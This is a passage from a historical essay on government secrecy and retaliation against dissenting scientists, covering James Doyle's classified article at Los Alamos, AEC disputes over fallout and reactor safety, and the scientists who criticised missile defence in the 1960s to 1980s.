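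James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1997, mostly on how to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals. In his spare time he wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?" for Survival, a journal published in London. He argued that nuclear deterrence was a "myth", that luck had prevented several catastrophes during the Cold War, and that the United States would be safer if every country gave up its nuclear weapons. President Barack Obama had endorsed the same goal. But the laboratory existed to design and maintain nuclear weapons, and it was trying to secure a $6.5 billion factory to make their plutonium cores.

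The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) gives the fullest account of what followed. Doyle recalls a meeting at which a senior manager who had read a draft told him to balance it with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons. His supervisor, who was there, confirms that nobody mentioned secrets. Laboratory rules did not require Doyle to submit private writing for classification review, but he submitted the article anyway. Diana Hollis, an analyst in the classification office, approved it for unlimited release on January 29, 2013, according to the Department of Energy's *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), and *Survival* put it online a few days later.

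On February 6, two security officers came to Doyle's desk and told him that the article contained classified information. A scientist in the laboratory's weapons directorate and a staff member of the House Armed Services Committee had each asked whether it did. A committee spokesperson later said that the staffer had asked only about classification and had not objected to Doyle's opinions.

The next day Doyle and three other trained reviewers told Daniel Gerth, the chief classification officer, that they saw nothing secret in the article. Gerth overruled them, and officials at the Energy and State Departments later agreed with him.

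The laboratory did not try to get the article taken down, according to Survival's editor, but its officials did try to delete Doyle's copies. They told him to bring in his home computer, which held drafts, and said he would lose a day's pay for every day he refused. He gave in and watched a specialist delete files for twenty minutes. He says the specialist missed one. The laboratory put him on unpaid leave for a day, cancelled his work travel and suspended his clearance to see nuclear weapons information for a month. It also withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.

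### The probable secret

Officials have never said publicly which words were classified. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) concluded that the problem was most likely a passing reference to Israel's nuclear weapons, which are widely known but not officially acknowledged by Israel or the United States. Doyle had complained that Gerth relied on Classification Bulletin WPN-136. When a researcher later requested the bulletin, the government released a heavily redacted copy whose title refers to "the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability". The title strongly supports the Center's conclusion.

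Because Doyle had a security clearance, he was not allowed to write that Israel has nuclear weapons, though a newspaper columnist can write it without breaking any rule. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the Energy Department's classification office, argued that when a publication identifies its author as a laboratory employee, readers infer that he is drawing on what he learned at the lab. The AEC had used much the same argument against Bethe in 1950.

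The argument has some force, because a government that has avoided confirming a fact for decades has a diplomatic reason to stop its employees from confirming it casually. But Doyle's article carried a note saying that he did not speak for the laboratory, and a foreign intelligence service would have learned nothing from a political scientist's mention of Israel in a list of countries.

The rule also gave officials a reason to act against almost anyone who mentioned the subject, so it matters whether they applied it evenly. In *Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015), a letter to the energy secretary, Doyle wrote that two months after classifying his article, Gerth had cleared a laboratory magazine piece that contained the same information and was written by a board member of the company running Los Alamos. If he is right, this is the best evidence that officials objected to his opinions. The Department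 of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015) gives his claim some support. It includes an analyst's complaint that the classification officer never explained why he had classified one article but not others on the same subject.

### The layoff

Los Alamos laid Doyle off on July 8, 2014. Two weeks earlier, the Energy Department had rejected his complaint that the laboratory was retaliating against him. On July 7, the Center for Public Integrity had asked the department's nuclear weapons agency about the dispute.

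The laboratory said that it had no money for work in Doyle's field and that his writing had nothing to do with the layoff. There is evidence for this. His former supervisor, who respected him, said it had been hard for years to find funding for his expertise, and the layoff came seventeen months after the article appeared. A large laboratory also probably cannot arrange a layoff overnight, which makes the journalists' inquiry less damning than it looks.

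There is also evidence against it. Doyle was the only person in his group of about fifty to lose his job, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* reports that the laboratory laid off only fourteen of its more than 10,000 employees that year. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, put the odds of Doyle being the one chosen from his group at 2 percent, but that figure is fair only if managers chose at random. Advocacy groups made a better argument in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Letter to the Department of Energy Regarding Termination of Dr. James Doyle* (2014), where they wrote that hundreds of other employees were short of funding and kept their jobs.

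The two explanations may be connected. An analyst who can no longer read intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes can work on fewer projects, so their salary is harder to fund. Even if the laboratory laid Doyle off for lack of funding, its earlier sanction could have made that funding harder to find.

In September 2014 Frank Klotz, the head of the nuclear weapons agency, asked the Energy Department's inspector general to find out whether Doyle had lost his job because of the article. The inspector general's report the following February dealt with a different complaint, about the classification office. The inspector general found that the chief classification officer had failed to distribute a bulletin on time or explain it, and that this had led to several mistakes. One of them closely matches Doyle's case, though the report does not name him. In that case, the inspector general considered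 the decision to clear the article the mistake. A spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the inquiry had not examined whether officials were classifying too much.

Doyle's second complaint, about the layoff, got further than the first. *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* (Jacobson, 2015) reported that mediation began that January. In August the company running the laboratory asked the department to dismiss the complaint. Doyle wrote to the energy secretary that the investigation Klotz had requested still had not taken place.

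### Contesting a secret that anyone can read

Doyle could not defend his article in public because he could not identify it. His nondisclosure agreement covered anything the laboratory considered classified, which now included the article. In his appeal to the energy secretary, *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (Mark S. Zaid, P.C., 2014), Doyle's lawyer would neither confirm nor deny that the disputed article was the one in *Survival*, but included a link to it.

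Doyle also could not show the public that Gerth had misread the rule, WPN-136, because most of it is secret too. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Grant F. Smith* (2016) explains that the department would not release the rest of the rule because part of it was classified and the remainder would have given readers insight into "the types of documents the government considers to be classified".

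Doyle could argue more freely inside the government, where he said that Gerth should have followed a different bulletin, which tells employees how to avoid commenting on classified information that is already public. The officials who reviewed Gerth's ruling had to decide whether the information was classified, which did not settle whether anyone had invoked the rule because they disliked the article. David Clark, who investigated for the laboratory, did consider that question. He reported in September 2013 that everyone had acted in good faith and that there was "no evidence of infringement of intellectual freedom", but he did not detail how he had reached that conclusion. He also found the classification guidance "vague and confusing".

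That vagueness worked against Doyle when he sought protection as a whistleblower. To qualify, he had to show he had reported a "substantial violation" of a law, rule or regulation. The department's hearings office said that "a debatable assertion that an official misapplied classification guidance" was not enough. This standard is a problem because vaguer guidance makes any claim that an official misapplied it more debatable.

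Zaid also cited the 2009 White House order on classification, which bars officials from reclassifying information that the government has properly declassified and released unless the agency head approves in writing and they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. Nobody could recover an article that had been online for a week. But the inspector general had described the first reviews as errors, which suggests an answer. If Hollis cleared the article by mistake, the information in it had been classified all along, and Gerth had not reclassified anything. On that reading, official approval does not protect an author if a more senior official later disagrees. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman ruled against Doyle that September.

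Doyle's loss of access to foreign intelligence was even harder to challenge. Zaid explained that Doyle could have appealed if the laboratory had revoked his access. Instead, the laboratory said he no longer needed it for his work and stopped sponsoring him, a step that a manager described as routine. Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair, but he at least received written charges and could call witnesses.

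The article still reached the public, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, observed that the laboratory had brought it a much larger audience. Doyle kept writing, and in January 2015 he published a report calling for more spending on ways to verify disarmament. The physicist Frank von Hippel feared a "chilling message" for outsiders too, since anyone whose work depends on access could lose that access by criticising policies the laboratory values. That is plausible, but he was predicting this effect rather than reporting that it had happened.

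There is firmer evidence that officials wanted to control more of what employees wrote. Clark recommended that Los Alamos staff submit anything related to their work for review, even if they wrote it as private citizens. A physicist who wrote a newspaper article about arms control in her spare time would have to show it to the laboratory first, as Doyle had voluntarily done with his own article.

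## Fallout and reactor safety under the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC was already building and testing the country's nuclear weapons, and it paid for much of the research on how radiation affects people. Anyone who wanted to know whether fallout was harmful or a reactor might melt down usually had to get the evidence from an agency with an interest in the answer. Outsiders who study frontier AI similarly depend on the companies that sell it for evidence.

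Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history written at the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, found that the AEC devoted most of its attention and money to weapons and to promoting nuclear power. The AEC could usually keep its critics short of evidence about reactors without classifying anything. Secrecy was more useful to it in the earlier dispute over fallout, because the fallout came from weapons.

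### Measuring fallout with baby teeth

*I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that in the 1950s the AEC wanted to know how many nuclear weapons could explode before the fallout endangered humanity. The agency began studying this in secret, under Project Sunshine, so outsiders could not check the early measurements.

The AEC was reassuring in public. It set off eleven nuclear explosions above the Nevada desert in the spring of 1953, and 4,390 of the 11,710 sheep grazing to the north and east died that spring and summer. The AEC blamed "unprecedented cold weather" in a press release, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2024), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. Cold can kill lambs, so testing that explanation would have required radiation readings, and the AEC ran the test site.

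Some fallout was easier for outsiders to study. Nuclear explosions produce radioactive strontium-90, which is so similar to calcium that it follows calcium from the soil into grass, cows, milk and finally children's bones and teeth. In April 1958 scientists and other residents of St. Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. According to the committee's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a one-page article by the biochemist Herman Kalckar in *Nature* that August inspired them to collect baby teeth, and they started in December.

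A baby tooth takes up strontium while it is forming, around the time of birth, and keeps much of it until it falls out. Researchers who know when and where a child was born can use the tooth to estimate how much strontium was in the local diet at that time. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. Dentists and scout troops helped volunteers hand out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. The volunteers clipped each tooth, in its envelope, to a card with details of the child. The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to Washington University in St. Louis, whose scientists measured the strontium.

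Children born in 1964 had about fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, Medical Xpress (2009) reports. Levels fell quickly after the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere under a 1963 treaty. The tooth survey showed that children had absorbed fallout, but not how much it had hurt them, because it did not cover cancer. Federal researchers estimated in 2002 that fallout had caused 15,000 cancer deaths nationwide, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

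The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the treaty. The fifty-fold increase cannot have persuaded him, because children born in 1964 did not start losing their teeth until about 1970. Earlier results, from children born in the first half of the 1950s, may have helped.

The same article claims that any scientist who questioned nuclear tests in the late 1950s risked Oppenheimer's fate. That is too strong, since the St. Louis scientists questioned them openly for years. They could do their research with teeth and a laboratory, without clearance or AEC records. Independent studies of illness among weapons workers and their neighbours, however, were impossible without data on radioactive releases and workers' doses, which only the AEC and its contractors held.

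### Gofman and Tamplin's estimate

In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Most scientists who examined the claim rejected it, including some who usually disagreed with the AEC. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that Sternglass had exaggerated at least a hundredfold. But Tamplin still estimated that fallout could have killed as many as 4,000 infants and 8,000 fetuses.

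John Totter, who directed the AEC's biology and medicine division, suggested that Tamplin publish his criticism of Sternglass in a popular magazine and send his own estimate to a technical journal, where experts would review it. This was ordinary scientific advice, since Totter thought the estimate was wrong, but it would also have kept the alarming estimate in a journal for specialists while the public read the reassuring criticism. Tamplin refused and published both in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

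He and John Gofman, a physician and chemist who ran Livermore's biomedical programme, then turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the general population an average dose of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, excluding medical and natural radiation. In October 1969 the two men told a meeting of engineers in San Francisco that if every American received that dose, about 16,000 more people would develop cancer or leukaemia each year. Walker gives the figure as 17,000.

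The estimate depended on the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small. About 200 million people receiving 0.17 rads each a year would together receive 34 million "person-rads" a year, so an estimate of 16,000 cases implies one extra cancer for roughly every 2,100 person-rads. Gofman and Tamplin had to estimate the risk using data on people who had received far higher doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs, and nobody knew whether the same risk per rad applied at a fraction of a rad.

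Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that radiation did no harm below a certain threshold. He had studied people who had absorbed radium at work or as patients, and found no cancers among those with less than 0.1 microcuries left in their bodies. Gofman and Tamplin (1969) used his own figures to dispute this conclusion in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, which they submitted to a Senate subcommittee.

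Of the 40 people in Evans's study who carried between 1 and 10 microcuries, 14 had cancer. Gofman and Tamplin took 5.5 microcuries as the typical amount in that group. Dividing 14 by 40, and then by 5.5, gives a risk of about 0.064 per microcurie. Another 80 people carried between 0.01 and 0.1 microcuries, typically 0.055. If risk is proportional to dose, that group should have had about 0.28 cancers (80 × 0.064 × 0.055). The chance of finding none was therefore more than 70 percent, even if there was no safe dose. The study was too small to settle the question, and Gofman and Tamplin conceded that it did not prove their own assumption either.

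The AEC's scientists argued that a dose spread over years probably does less harm than the same dose received at once, and that Gofman and Tamplin had reinterpreted old data without adding any. They also saw no way for the whole population to receive close to the permitted dose, because the limits applied at the plant boundary and most people lived much farther away. Victor Bond of Brookhaven, another AEC-funded laboratory, said that the two men had given a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population". One AEC commissioner estimated that all the nuclear plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

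Gofman and Tamplin had already acknowledged that nobody was receiving such doses. They objected that the guidelines would allow such doses, and they wanted the limit cut at least tenfold. The AEC's own regulatory staff was privately proposing an even larger cut, but the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC blocked it in early 1970.

### Pressure at Livermore

The commissioners considered requiring scientists at AEC laboratories to clear their public statements in advance, but decided against it. But in December 1969 Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a paper that called for a halt to building nuclear plants. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had threatened to withhold Tamplin's travel money and had left little of the paper "but the prepositions and conjunctions". Walker found this exaggerated, since the paper Tamplin delivered was still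 forceful, but he called the censorship indefensible.

By July 1970 Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Gofman lost two of twelve, which he did not consider a reprisal. The laboratory said that its whole budget had shrunk, that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement and that some of his work no longer deserved support. There were cuts across the laboratory, but Tamplin lost far more than others did, and the AEC made little effort to explain why his work had suddenly become a low priority. AEC staff had also written a paper on the advantages and drawbacks of "definitive action" against the two men. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, thought that firing them would backfire. Walker concluded that the cut was "retaliatory in intent and effect", and his judgement carries weight because he also criticised Gofman and Tamplin's science and manners.

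According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, the AEC later threatened to withdraw $250,000 for Gofman's own cancer research, the National Cancer Institute declined to replace the money, and he resigned and returned to the University of California at Berkeley. The magazine blames a government-wide blacklist, but a rejected grant application is weak evidence of one. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* refers readers to Totter for a conflicting account of Gofman's disputes with the AEC.

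No one classified Gofman and Tamplin's estimate. The AEC correctly pointed out that they could go on criticising radiation limits without Tamplin's staff because they relied on published research. Their criticism became harsher, and they raised their estimate to 32,000 and accused AEC officials of lacking "a shred of honesty". The loss of Tamplin's staff was most likely to deter other scientists at AEC laboratories from speaking out, but how many it deterred is unknown.

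In January 1970 the government responded to Gofman and Tamplin by promising a review of the risks. It then asked the National Academy of Sciences to carry out the review. The Academy's twenty-member committee included Bond. Its report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972), estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year if everyone received it. The committee thought 6,000 most likely and called the guideline "unnecessarily high".

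That was well below 32,000 but fairly close to the original estimate, especially since Gofman and Tamplin had counted cancer cases and the Academy counted only deaths. The committee also supported the AEC's main point, because it expected nuclear power to expose the average American to less than 0.001 rem a year if plants worked as planned and had no catastrophic accidents. (For this kind of radiation, a rem is about the same as a rad.) At that dose, the committee's most likely estimate scales down proportionally to about 35 deaths a year and its highest to about 88.

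By then the AEC had proposed design targets for power reactors that would reduce the public's exposure to about a hundredth of the old limit. Walker credits Gofman and Tamplin with helping bring this about. In a later review of low-level radiation, the National Academies still supported the assumption that even the smallest dose may slightly raise cancer risk.

### The accident study that stayed in draft

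In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor disaster, and companies would not build reactors without that cover. Congress planned to provide $500 million of government insurance and asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven answered in a report known as WASH-740, which the AEC published in 1957. They thought a catastrophe was very unlikely but that the worst one could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage.

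The insurance law was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Representative Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study first. Some officials hoped for milder results because engineers had improved reactor safety systems, but reactors had also become several times larger. Because they were asked for a worst case, Brookhaven's scientists assumed that the safety systems failed and the reactor building had a large hole in it. They found that radioactivity could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The worst consequences would be 40 to 100 times as bad as those in the 1957 report.

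One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, which the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* and other accounts present as the study's result. Walker found that Brookhaven soon dropped casualty figures because they were very uncertain and likely to cause alarm. The draft that Brookhaven planned to publish separately estimated the damage at $17 billion.

Clifford Beck, who led the project for the AEC, hoped to balance these numbers by showing how unlikely such an accident was. He hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined records covering 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor each year. Such a short record could not have supported a much lower limit, because even if 1,500 reactor-years pass without a catastrophe,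 the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,500. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* points out that this rate would allow two major accidents a year in a country with 1,000 reactors.

The AEC now needed its estimates of a reactor accident to be severe enough to justify the insurance law but mild enough to persuade people to live near reactors. Commissioner John Palfrey argued for publishing the results. He told his colleagues they seemed to be saying that the risk was "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the industry to bear.

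The AEC showed its drafts to an industry association, whose safety committee wanted the results kept vague. In June 1965 Seaborg told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report, but he did not say how much more. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen publicly accused the AEC of suppressing the study that October, but he could not show readers what was in it.

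According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the drafts remained unpublished until 1973, when the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act request. The AEC had withheld the drafts without classifying them. This was easier because no official had to identify any harm to national security.

Officials had reason to worry that opponents would quote the worst case and leave out the odds. Walker also thinks publication would have taught engineers little. But publication would have let outsiders dispute the assumptions, which they could not do while the AEC denied that a new report existed. Estimates of an accident's consequences still differed in 1975. That year, the government's Reactor Safety Study predicted smaller consequences than earlier reports had. A group of physicists who had reviewed reactor safety found no cause for serious short-term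 concern, but told Physics Today that a major accident would probably harm more people than experts had supposed.

### What the AEC's own engineers thought

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its core is still decaying. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt. In late 1970 the AEC tested such a system on a small model in Idaho. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe.

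The model was too crude to prove that real systems would fail, but the computer programs that engineers used to design those systems had not predicted the result. In June 1971 the AEC adopted interim safety rules that relied on similar programs. Every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet the rules.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at MIT in 1969, checked the rules. Its main investigators were Daniel Ford, a young economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist who admitted he was unsure at first how the two main types of reactor differed. They learned that the AEC assumed the core would keep its shape during an accident. But in tests at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum the rules allowed.

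The AEC had cancelled funding for those tests soon after the troubling results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after such an accident. He was not an opponent of nuclear power, and six years earlier he had complained that Brookhaven's worst-case study would damage it.

Ford and Kendall could get this far because the civilian reactor programme was unclassified. The AEC did not distribute many of its technical reports widely, but Ford collected some while visiting its headquarters as a consultant. In November 1971 he and his colleagues went to Oak Ridge, where they were surprised that the scientists shared most of their doubts, and they came home with more documents. If the work had been classified, the Oak Ridge scientists could have committed a crime by handing those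 documents over.

In January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings on emergency cooling before a board of its own employees (Ford and Kendall, 1974). The AEC refused to let critics subpoena documents or witnesses. But when their lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, it released most of the internal memos he wanted. He received others by mail in unmarked envelopes.

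*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* is the fullest account of what followed. It was written soon afterwards and is sympathetic to the critics, though it quotes the transcript at length. One memo showed that Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two of the AEC's own safety experts, had objected to the whole approach four weeks before the AEC adopted the rules. They wrote that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to justify licensing reactors. Colmar later told the board that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason".

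Cherry asked whether any of the officials who had drafted the rules could not personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He said that if one number in the calculations were 20 percent lower, which was within the measurement uncertainty, an approved cooling system might fail to prevent a meltdown. His chairman disagreed, then admitted under questioning that Lauben understood the matter better than he did. Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist who had run the cancelled tests, said that many colleagues shared his concerns, and read out twenty-eight names when asked to prove it.

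Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, testified that the AEC reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication. The agency had made the laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, accepted the word "censoring" but said he was only keeping speculation out of factual reports. Haire believed Shaw's office wanted to avoid answering questions from the public.

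Several of these people soon changed jobs. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearings began, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his position after testifying. His employer denied retaliating, but the company's president had warned that employees who damaged relations with the AEC might lose their jobs. However, James Schlesinger, then the AEC's chairman, told the director of Oak Ridge that his scientists should give their views "fully and without reservation".

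Kendall told the hearing that the AEC's experts knew far more about reactors than he did. The trouble, he said, was "that they are not heard". He could speak freely because MIT paid his salary, but his criticism drew on work the experts had shown him. If the AEC had been able to classify that work, his independence would have been much less useful.

The critics won the argument about what the AEC's experts believed but had less success in changing the agency's actions. In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told local licensing boards to ignore the cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants. It adopted somewhat stricter rules in December 1973. By then a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw. The AEC closed in January 1975, and its power to regulate passed to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which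 was not responsible for promoting nuclear power.

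## Missile defence and the critics who had held clearances

Henry Kendall could challenge the AEC's reactor rules because the research behind them was unclassified. Much of the research on missile defence was secret, including most official studies of whether it would work. Yet in 1969 critics of missile defence came within one vote of stopping it in the Senate. Several of the most effective critics had spent years studying it as government advisers.

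### How to get a warhead past a defence

In September 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced Sentinel, a "light" system to protect American cities from the few missiles that China might soon have. Radars would track the incoming warheads. A long-range interceptor called Spartan would try to destroy them above the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion, and a short-range one called Sprint would target any that got through.

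The following March, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in Scientific American how an attacker could defeat such a system. Bethe had written the article that the magazine burned in 1950. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had drawn up the plan for the first full hydrogen bomb test.

The critics pointed out that a long-range missile spends most of its half-hour flight in space, where there is no air to slow anything down. A heavy warhead and a light balloon released together therefore travel side by side, and if the balloon has a metal coating, the two can look alike on radar. An attacker can send many balloons with each warhead, so the defenders have to shoot at every object or guess which one is the warhead. The attacker can also scatter chaff, fine wire cut to half the radar's wavelength. Chaff reflects radar so strongly that a cloud of it hides whatever is inside, and the cloud can be too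 big for one interceptor to clear.

The defenders could wait until the objects enter the atmosphere, where they can tell them apart because air slows balloons and wire far more than it slows a warhead. But by then the warhead is so close to its target that only Sprint can still reach it, and each Sprint base protects a small area. The attacker can pick a city without a base, or send more warheads than the base has interceptors.

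An attacker could also blind the radars by exploding a warhead high above the target. The explosion and its radioactive debris knock electrons loose from the air, which then absorbs or bends radar signals for a while. Other warheads can arrive behind this screen. The defenders' own nuclear interceptors might cause the same problem.

These tricks are cheap compared with the defences needed to counter them, and the attacker can choose among them after seeing what the defenders have built. Garwin and Bethe concluded that China could get past the light system, and that building it would encourage the Soviet Union to add more missiles.

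None of this depended on classified information. Air resistance is textbook physics, and bomber crews had dropped chaff over Germany in the Second World War. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, government advisers had argued since the early 1960s that such "penetration aids" would defeat a missile defence, and some of that argument had reached the newspapers. Garwin and Bethe did not need to know the frequency of a Sentinel radar, because their argument applied to any radar.

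But a reader who followed the physics could still wonder whether the Pentagon had a secret way to tell a balloon from a warhead. Garwin and Bethe were unusually well placed to know. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* (Garwin, 2022), Garwin calls the article a "physics-based public summary" of work they had done since 1957 for the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House. An official could hardly tell them that seeing the classified studies would change their minds. Readers could check the physics themselves, but they had to trust Garwin and Bethe that nothing secret overturned it.

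The AEC had argued in 1950 that an insider who repeats a public idea tells the enemy which ideas to take seriously. That was also true here, but the risk was smaller because Soviet engineers trying to get past an American defence would surely have thought of balloons.

### The advisers go to the Senate

People with no access to secrets also did useful work. The chapter *Stopping Sentinel* in *Advice and Dissent* describes how Mack, a critic from the University of Washington, found out where the Army might put its missiles by writing to local newspapers and city officials. By early summer 1968 he could tell a congressman that at least seven of the first ten sites were very close to population centres. Suburban residents objected to having nuclear weapons nearby. When President Nixon announced his own version of the system in March 1969, he moved the sites away from the cities and renamed it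 Safeguard.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no opposing witnesses in 1968. Senator Albert Gore's subcommittee of the Foreign Relations Committee now heard several, including Bethe and two former presidential science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky. Senator William Fulbright challenged the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to name independent scientists who supported the system. Laird sent a list of eight. Gore invited four, and three came. They endorsed Safeguard but did not try to rebut the technical objections.

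Laird's deputy, David Packard, said he had consulted outside scientists too, and named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that he and Packard had run into each other at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky thought the decision to build Safeguard was unwise.

On August 6, 1969, the Senate voted on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith that would have halted Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defences. Voteview's *Vote 54* records a 50 to 50 tie. A tied amendment fails, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out, so Safeguard would have survived without Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote, which many accounts credit with saving it. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research on Safeguard but not deployment, lost by 49 to 51, according to Voteview's *Vote 55*.

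Nixon had planned twelve sites, but only one became operational, in 1975. The critics were not solely responsible for this, because a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences.

In 1970 the administration asked for money to expand Safeguard. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, testified to senators that he had asked a group of scientists, including opponents of Safeguard, to set politics aside and review it. He said they had reported that "this equipment will do the job". When the senators asked to see the report, officials told them it was confidential.

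Two members of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the report had taken no such position. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle. About a month later, the Pentagon released the report, which said that a more cost-effective way to defend American missile bases could be devised and that the group had not agreed on whether Safeguard would stop a Chinese attack. If everyone in the group had kept quiet, the senators would have had only Foster's account of it.

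Most serving members of the President's committee kept quiet. *Advice and Dissent* reports that nearly all of them thought Safeguard senseless and the administration asked them not to say so in public. The administration made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to give the system qualified support.

### Who gave the critics access

President Eisenhower brought the committee into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. According to *Advice and Dissent*, it was meant partly to counterbalance the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. Members could read secret studies, but most worked for universities or companies. Garwin's contract with IBM let him spend a third of his time advising the government, and he told the company only in general terms what he was doing. He later called the contract essential to his work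 in Washington.

The JASON group, founded in 1960, also combines access to classified information with some independence from the government. Its members are mostly academic scientists who spend part of the summer on government studies, many of them classified. They choose their own new members, which gives them some protection from the officials who pay for their work. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency dropped the group after it refused to admit people the agency had proposed, but another Pentagon office took over the contract.

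The scientists who opposed Safeguard did not suffer as Oppenheimer had in 1954. Garwin, Drell and Goldberger signed a report on spy satellites for the White House in July 1971. That August, Garwin and Drell secretly briefed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on the subject.

In the autumn of 1972, the members of their committee learned that Nixon was getting rid of it. They were told at a meeting called to discuss how to improve their relations with him. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez announced as he left. Guyford Stever, who was arriving late, recorded the remark in his memoir, *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002).

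People usually attribute the committee's closure to members and former members who had publicly opposed Safeguard and a planned supersonic airliner. Garwin had led a negative review of the airliner for the White House and later testified about it in Congress, and he thinks this may have contributed. Stever ran the National Science Foundation and inherited some of the committee's duties, so he knew the officials involved. He agrees that public dissent was an immediate reason, but finds it simplistic as a full explanation. The National Security Council had taken over much of the committee's military work in the 1960s, and White House staff had been losing confidence in their scientists since the Vietnam War. Stever's account suggests that dissent helped end a committee that was already weak.

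A president can dismiss advisers without accusing them of anything. In 2001 the new Bush administration dismissed the entire State Department advisory board on arms control that Garwin chaired, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001).

### Seven months in review

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars, was to include directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. Scientists disagreed about whether such weapons were possible, so the American Physical Society (APS) set up a study group to find out.

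The Pentagon gave the group access to classified information and could hardly dismiss its members as hostile outsiders, since several worked for military or nuclear weapons laboratories. The co-chairs were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser.

*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and colleagues, 1987) found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It gave figures that other physicists could use. The best chemical lasers produced a little over 200 kilowatts, and even the least demanding task would take a hundred times as much, or more than 20 megawatts. Excimer lasers had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules and needed at least 100 megajoules,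 10,000 times as much. The group estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work.

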